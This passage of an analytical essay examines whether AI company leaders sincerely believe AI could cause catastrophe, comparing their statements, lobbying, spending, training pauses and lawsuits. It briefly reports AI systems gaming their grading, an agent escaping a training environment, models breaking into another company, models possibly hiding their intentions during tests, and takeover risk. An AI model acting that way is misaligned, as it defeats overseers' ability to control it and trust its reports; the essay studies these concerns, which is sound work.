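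His longest recent discussion of the subject is the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described how well things could go. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. The title alludes to the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

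Amodei also criticizes "doomerism" in the essay. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and objects more broadly to thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. So he accepts that catastrophe is possible but rejects Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's near-certainty that it will happen. A 25% risk is consistent with that position, although it is five times Carlsmith's original estimate.

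Amodei also holds the speed premise. In a debate with Hassabis, transcribed by A Letter a Day, he discussed how long it would take for AI to build better AI. He acknowledged that AI can't speed up every part of the process, such as making chips, but he could easily see it taking a few years and found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

In July 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down" (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, he said that all countries and AI labs would have to agree to a pause (Good Morning America, 2026). By September 13, 2026, he was telling CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Within 14 months, he had come to more or less fit the description he had resented, though he might answer that he had only ever objected to slowing down unilaterally.

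### The older technology companies

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, is the least dismissive head of an older company. On a podcast in 2025 he said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that humanity would be more likely to rally against the risk as it grew. This is reasonable if the danger grows slowly and in public, but much less reassuring if either the speed premise or the concealment premise is true, because people can't rally against something they haven't noticed. Pichai expected AGI to take a bit longer than five years. In Paris, a few months before the podcast, he had said that the biggest risk could be "missing out".

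Mark Zuckerberg accepts the arrival premise. In 2025 he said that superintelligence was close and would "empower" individuals. But in 2024 he called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI". Like officials who worry mainly about China, he is more concerned about who controls the system than about the system itself. He has held roughly this view since at least 2016, when he was asked whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical and answered "more hysterical".

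The clearest statements from two other chief executives date from 2023. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that June that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker in November that AI was no different from how microwaves work, because all it did was process data. Both remarks predate the incidents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what either man thinks now. Huang was still not an ally of the founders who worry about AI risk in 2025, when Amodei accused him of misrepresenting Amodei's motives.

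Mustafa Suleyman doesn't fit neatly into either group. He co-founded DeepMind and signed the 2023 extinction statement as head of the startup Inflection AI. He now runs Microsoft's AI division, which in November 2025 set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits. He thus treats superintelligence as achievable and control as something developers have to design for.

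### China's developers

The heads of Chinese AI companies have said much less. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. A DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference that year that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. He feared that it would free people from work entirely and "shake society to its core", which is a different concern from misaligned AI. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks, and its review doesn't cover Moonshot.

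Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. None of the American chief executives discussed here is known to have signed, although American companies often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to stop. Zhang's signature shows that a Chinese executive could endorse a ban in public, but not what he would do if Beijing wanted him to race to build superintelligence.

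### Which premises they hold

No leader in this table has clearly stated the concealment premise, so it has no column. "Partly" means a leader accepts some of the premise or has conceded it with heavy qualifications, and "open" means the statements above don't settle whether the leader accepts it.

| Leader | Latest statement | Arrival | Speed | Control | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Affirms | Open | Affirms | Affirms |
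| Musk, SpaceX and xAI | September 2026 | Affirms | Open | Affirms | Affirms |
| Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | Affirms | Partly | Affirms | Affirms |
| Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | November 2025 | Partly | Open | Partly | Affirms |
| Zhang, Z.ai | October 2025 | Open | Open | Affirms | Partly |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | Affirms | Open | Plays down | Plays down |
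| Pichai, Google | 2025 | Affirms | Open | Partly | Partly |
| Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | Open | Open | Denies | Denies |
| Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023 | Plays down | Plays down | Open | Open |

The speed column is mostly empty because leaders tend to give a date for AGI without saying how long the next step would take. Altman's entry is based on a company statement that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it.

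The table supports the expected pattern, but it compares founders' statements from 2026 with remarks by Nadella and Huang from 2023. A fairer comparison uses only 2023, when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement in May and Nadella said in June that he wasn't worried. The founders and Nadella therefore differed before the recent incidents, which may have widened the gap.

Whether leaders speak publicly about extreme risks seems to depend less on their employer than on whether they founded a company to build AGI. Such founders already believe that AGI is possible and would change everything, so they are more likely to have thought about how it could go wrong. Someone who rises to run a search or software company needn't have any view on AGI. Leaders with the same employer also differ. Hassabis and Pichai both work for Google's parent company, yet the Future of Life Institute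 found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and Google's do not. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, but Nadella did not.

The four founders' statements are also not independent of one another, because their companies' histories are closely connected. Altman spoke more calmly about the risk in the years when OpenAI was growing fastest, which suggests that a founder's position can affect what he says even if it doesn't affect what he thinks.

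### Below the chief executives

Paul Christiano's warnings are among the most severe from anyone with a formal role at a frontier company. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control to an acceptable level. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says he attends the company's own board as a non-voting observer. His seat on the safety and security committee may matter more, because the committee has the final say over releasing new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

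He went further in November, when he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The three-year timeframe means that he accepts the arrival premise as well as the control premise. He didn't give a probability. In 2023 he estimated that most people would survive half of all AI takeovers, so a high risk of takeover doesn't imply that he thinks extinction is likely.

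Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on September 6 that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, is more guarded. She signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in August 2026 she told Fortune that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. She still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Her answer is arguably more honest than a percentage, since nobody has a reliable way of calculating one. But Musk used nearly the same words a few weeks earlier to avoid a question, so a leader can say "not zero" without committing to much.

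### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, gives a broader view of what people inside the companies think. It had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*. By mid-August it had 1,376. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

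The letter says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Deseret News (2026) mistakenly described the request as slowing development until people can be sure of controlling the models.

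The text covers the speed and control premises but doesn't mention extinction, which the 2023 statement named without saying how it might happen. Amodei has signed both, so he is committed to more of the argument than if he had signed only one.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures by company from the first day. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
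|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The differences between the companies fit their reputations, but the share of employees who signed is a poor measure of opinion, because the totals include people in sales and other jobs far from research, and many employees may not have seen the letter on its first day. A larger share of the best-known researchers signed. SpaceX's AI division was missing from the letter, despite Musk's long record of warnings.

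The signers also disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". Both could sign because the letter's only request is for the option to slow down. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, came closest to the concealment premise. He wanted companies to be more open about how they use models internally, because the public can't make democratic decisions without that information.

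Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents to an ordinary reader and the end of humanity to a signer. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but considered this a strength, because it let more people sign. He concluded that many employees were "terrified". That is true of some of those he quotes, but the signatures show only that more than a thousand employees were willing to say that AI research could outpace human control, most of them under their own names.

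### Chief executives in other industries

By 2023, business leaders outside AI had also begun to consider whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In June 2023, 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, answered a survey at a summit organized by Yale. CNN reported that 8% thought AI could destroy humanity within five years and another 34% within ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried.

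On a separate question, 58% said that the potential for an AI catastrophe was not overstated. At least 16% must therefore have said both this and that AI could never destroy humanity. They may have been thinking of a catastrophe short of extinction, or answering quickly. The survey asked whether AI could destroy humanity, not how likely that was, so an executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could have been among the 42% who said it could. It was also conducted only seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when few of these executives would have had much experience with the technology. The survey is better evidence that the idea had spread quickly through business than that executives firmly believed it.

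## Whether company leaders act as if they believe it

The leaders who warn most about AI are also building the most capable systems. Critics and defenders have offered four explanations for the warnings:

1. Sincere belief: the leaders think the danger is real.
2. Marketing: a technology that might end the world sounds powerful, so the warnings attract investors, customers and recruits.
3. Burdening rivals: the leaders want rules that a rich company can afford and a startup can't. JD Vance hinted at this in his Paris speech, and David Sacks alleged a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Platformer recalls.
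4. Protection against blame: if something goes wrong, a leader who gave a warning can point to it.

One person can have all four motives, but each predicts different behavior.

| Explanation | Private messages | Lobbying | Spending | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The same fears as in public, even with nothing to sell | For rules that also bind the company | More on safety than customers demand | Yes if rivals do too, and sometimes alone |
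| Marketing | Little fear, or talk of fear as a sales tool | Against binding rules | On growth | Only in speeches |
| Burdening rivals | Plans to keep competitors out | For rules that are hardest on small companies | On growth and compliance | Only for others |
| Protection against blame | Guarded, with little in writing | For mild rules that are easy to follow | On audits and paperwork | Briefly, after an accident |

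Spending is the least useful test, because a sincere leader may also have a reason to build as fast as possible.

### The race argument

On May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Tech Emails quotes that line in its archive of court documents.

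The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whether or not we try.
2. How well this goes depends on who gets there first.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. Our joining won't make the others hurry so much that it cancels out the benefit.
5. Therefore, we should try to be first.

One objection is that every company in the race can make the same argument. OpenAI's founders made it about Google, and later founders could make it about OpenAI. Each may have been right about the company they were reacting to, but at most one of today's competitors can be the most careful. Each new company also makes the argument's first premise more convincing to the founders of the next.

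A simple model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose AGI built by the current leader would cause a catastrophe with probability *r*, and AGI built by a newcomer would do so with probability *c*. The newcomer has a chance *p* of getting there first, and the extra competition adds *h* to the risk. Joining makes the world safer only if:

*p*(*r* − *c*) > *h*

If *r* is 20%, *c* is 10% and *p* is 30%, the newcomer's greater care lowers the risk by three percentage points. If the extra hurry adds two points, the newcomer expects to lower the risk by one point overall. But if three newcomers join because they sincerely believe they will be more careful, and all are wrong, the risk rises from 20% to 26%.

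Rules that bound every racer would make the first premise false, so a worried leader who accepts the argument should welcome them.

### What they wrote before they had a product

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took only two hours to reject his claims. The jurors found that he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the founders betrayed their mission. But the case made years of their private messages public.

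The fears about AGI in those messages long predate ChatGPT. In November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws under which OpenAI would need its board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In February 2016, Musk thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He later testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

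In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Brockman, two of OpenAI's co-founders, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create one, but told Musk that the terms he was demanding would let him become a dictator too.

OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails to defend itself against Musk, so it had a reason to choose flattering ones. Altman sent the earliest to Musk, who was already known for his warnings about AI. Altman had no product to sell, but he was trying to persuade Musk to help, and Musk eventually donated about $38 million.

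The 2017 email is harder to explain as a sales pitch, because Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk, their biggest donor, over who would control AGI. They wrote that they had been afraid to raise their concerns in case they lost him as a partner. Within minutes he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. They also had ordinary reasons to resist him, since he wanted most of the shares and they admitted that the hope of a financial return had influenced their decisions.

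Altman described the same dispute in court. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company after he died, Musk suggested passing it to his children.

Fear of an AGI dictatorship assumes that AGI is possible and powerful, but it doesn't assume the control premise, because a dictator would need an AI that obeys. Brockman came much closer to the control and catastrophe premises in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that OpenAI had to put more effort into the "safety/control problem" and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

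In the same email, Brockman wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". This is the best evidence in the emails for the marketing explanation, although a company can care about safety and also notice that doing so wins support. Brockman also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That optimism may explain how he could write about everyone dying and still be comfortable building AGI. More than eight years later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reports.

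Other records are less flattering to OpenAI's leaders. Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a journal entry in which he had written, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time he was questioned. Altman testified that he has no direct stake, so personal wealth is a weaker explanation of his conduct. But in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". Former board members testified that they removed him in 2023 partly because of concerns about his honesty and candor, so his own statements about his motives need support from other evidence.

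An email Altman sent OpenAI's board in October 2022, quoted in Willison (2026), is the clearest private evidence of a wish to hold back rivals. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". But he planned to do this with a free product, not with frightening predictions or regulation. Someone who accepted the race argument might also want fewer competitors.

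### Lovely's case for sincerity

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in December 2024 that the founders' warnings were mostly genuine. His best argument is that the rest of the industry doesn't repeat them. If fear sold AI, the heads of Amazon, Apple and Nvidia would presumably spread it too. Instead, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Tim Cook avoided a question about extinction in 2023. Lovely also cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which says Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world, so he evidently thought the warnings were bad for business.

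Lovely's second argument is that warnings meant to sell a product should have become stronger once there was a product. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI launched, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He and Dario Amodei then sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. An employee at one of the leading companies also told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine, based on private conversations with "basically everyone relevant". The employee is anonymous and may like the people involved, but the account agrees with what Jacob Coxon said publicly two years later.

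The best reply is that a startup's needs differ from Amazon's. In 2015, OpenAI needed donors and talented researchers, and some of the most likely candidates already feared AI. Once it needed customers and light regulation, Altman sounded more cheerful. He sounded worried again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company and the public was angry. On this account, his tone has always followed OpenAI's needs. When a reader made a similar argument, Lovely largely agreed that it was possible, though he still guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

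This reply explains Altman's changes of tone better than constant fear would. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's other founders risked losing Musk, and it fits Anthropic less well, since its founders left a more successful company to start a competitor. The reply also matters less if both accounts are partly true, because someone can believe in a danger and still mention it mostly when that is useful.

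### What they lobby for

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of advanced AI. The governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI companies spread fear to bring about regulation, but it also casts some doubt on the view that OpenAI's leaders were desperate for someone to restrain the industry.

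OpenAI changed its position on September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent testing, incident reports and shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself. He wanted these rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or small developers. A company trying to keep newcomers out would want the rules to cover them. The rules would still affect OpenAI's largest competitors, but they would bind OpenAI as well.

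The rest of the announcement required little of OpenAI. Lehane endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed, including some that the company had previously declined to support. One is about children's use of chatbots, and another is about the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He didn't commit OpenAI to supporting any particular bill in Congress.

Senior people at OpenAI have also supported the other side of the debate over AI safety laws. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman had been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, the industry's political network, and that people considered Lehane a force behind it. OpenAI says it supported New York's RAISE Act, but the network campaigned mainly against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act. Politicians deciding whether to support the next safety law will probably pay more attention to that campaign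 than to OpenAI's endorsement.

Anthropic's lobbying is easier to compare with its public statements because one of its private proposals leaked. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

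Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown a month earlier, but the government would have struggled to impose one under Anthropic's bill. If a model can hide its intentions during tests, proof that a catastrophe is imminent may arrive too late to be useful. The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic wrote a bill that a Republican Congress might pass and Donald Trump might sign, but a company that wanted to appear responsible while keeping its freedom could have written the same one.

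### What the money shows

Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Its share offering on November 19 raised about $81 billion, which would cover 9% of the commitments.

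These commitments show that Anthropic expects to keep growing very quickly, but not what Amodei believes, because a company can use the same chips for safety research, for serving customers or for training a more dangerous model. The commitments also make a long pause more expensive, because Anthropic must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. Amodei considers a good outcome much more likely than a bad one, and someone who believed that and accepted the race argument might well sign the contracts. But a leader who seriously expected to stop for a year or two would want contracts that were easy to cancel.

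Share-offering documents are also a poor guide to leaders' sincerity, because lawyers have good reason to list any danger they can think of. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, and an investor who was warned will find it harder to sue. A prospectus that warned of losing control of AI could reflect real fear or ordinary legal caution.

### Pauses and proposed limits

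OpenAI has slowed its AI training at least twice. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason: preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's safety rules. In September, after an agent escaped a training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.

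The company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, but the company had launched Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing the August pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers, so the pause may have hurt its competitive position less than it appears. Siddiqui also reports that Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

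On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed a more permanent arrangement, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which AI labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

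Pachocki had suggested a way to measure progress towards such limits. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If it gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* pieces that actually come next, its average error, called the loss, is:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity scores even though this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing the scores "at a real cost to itself".

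Anthropic replied within two weeks of Pachocki's article. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, released the company's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn from rewards. A company at its limit could keep improving its models at that stage without changing its score.

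Limits on training compute also have problems. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Joe Biden's reporting threshold would not have covered them. Kaplan's objections to Pachocki's measure are therefore reasonable, but they would also be convenient for a company that didn't want a limit.

The exchange of data is better evidence of sincerity than the proposal. It is easy to propose a limit without giving a number, but publishing these scores helps competitors, and labs rarely do it. A sincere leader who accepts the race argument would also have reason to publish them, since rivals can't agree on a limit unless they can check one another's progress. So far, though, the two companies have only exchanged charts and have made no commitments to each other.

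### When warnings become evidence

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

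This counts against the idea that leaders give warnings to protect themselves. A warning shows that a company didn't hide the danger, but also that it knew about the danger and carried on. A careful lawyer would prefer a bland sentence in a prospectus to Altman's "lights out for all of us", or to Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. The wish to avoid blame better explains audits, incident reports and answers like "not zero". The lawsuit may also make leaders more guarded, so their future silence would be weaker evidence that they have stopped worrying.

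### Which explanations survive

Sincere belief is the best explanation for Amodei's warnings. He has continued them despite his irritation at being called a doomer, and he kept giving them as his company prepared to sell shares. Marketing to recruits may be a secondary motive. The leaked bill counts against him, though, because it shows that Anthropic asked for much less in private than his public statements would suggest. He seems to believe both that the danger is real and that Anthropic must stay near the front, and the second belief probably influences the company's actions more.

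A combination of real concern and opportunism fits Altman's record better than either alone. He wrote about the danger before he had a company to promote, and the pauses and published scores probably disadvantaged OpenAI somewhat. But he also stopped emphasizing the danger when that suited OpenAI, and returned to it when staying quiet had become difficult. The theory that he wants to burden small rivals with regulation fits the 2022 email about funding, but not OpenAI's request to exempt startups.

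Brockman's record is the most contradictory. His private email is among the bluntest statements of the catastrophe premise, and he co-wrote the proposal for limits, but he has also paid for a campaign that makes legislators afraid to pass such limits. He may think that badly written state laws would help China or slow useful work, but that doesn't explain why he would fund attacks on the sponsor of a law his own company supported.

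Musk's fear of other people's AI appears sincere, since he donated millions to counter Google when he had no AI company of his own. He has usually responded by seeking control himself. He demanded it at OpenAI and founded a competitor after he left. His lawsuit would have removed Altman and Brockman from their jobs, so he may also have wanted to burden a rival.

There is less evidence about Hassabis, because the emails are about him rather than by him. His willingness to back a pause if other developers joined is consistent with his warnings. But Google opposed SB 1047 and did not join the Paris Call, and it is unclear how much say he had in either decision.

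Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang have given few warnings about AI, but their reassurances deserve as much suspicion as other leaders' warnings, because Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all earn more if customers and legislators aren't afraid of AI.
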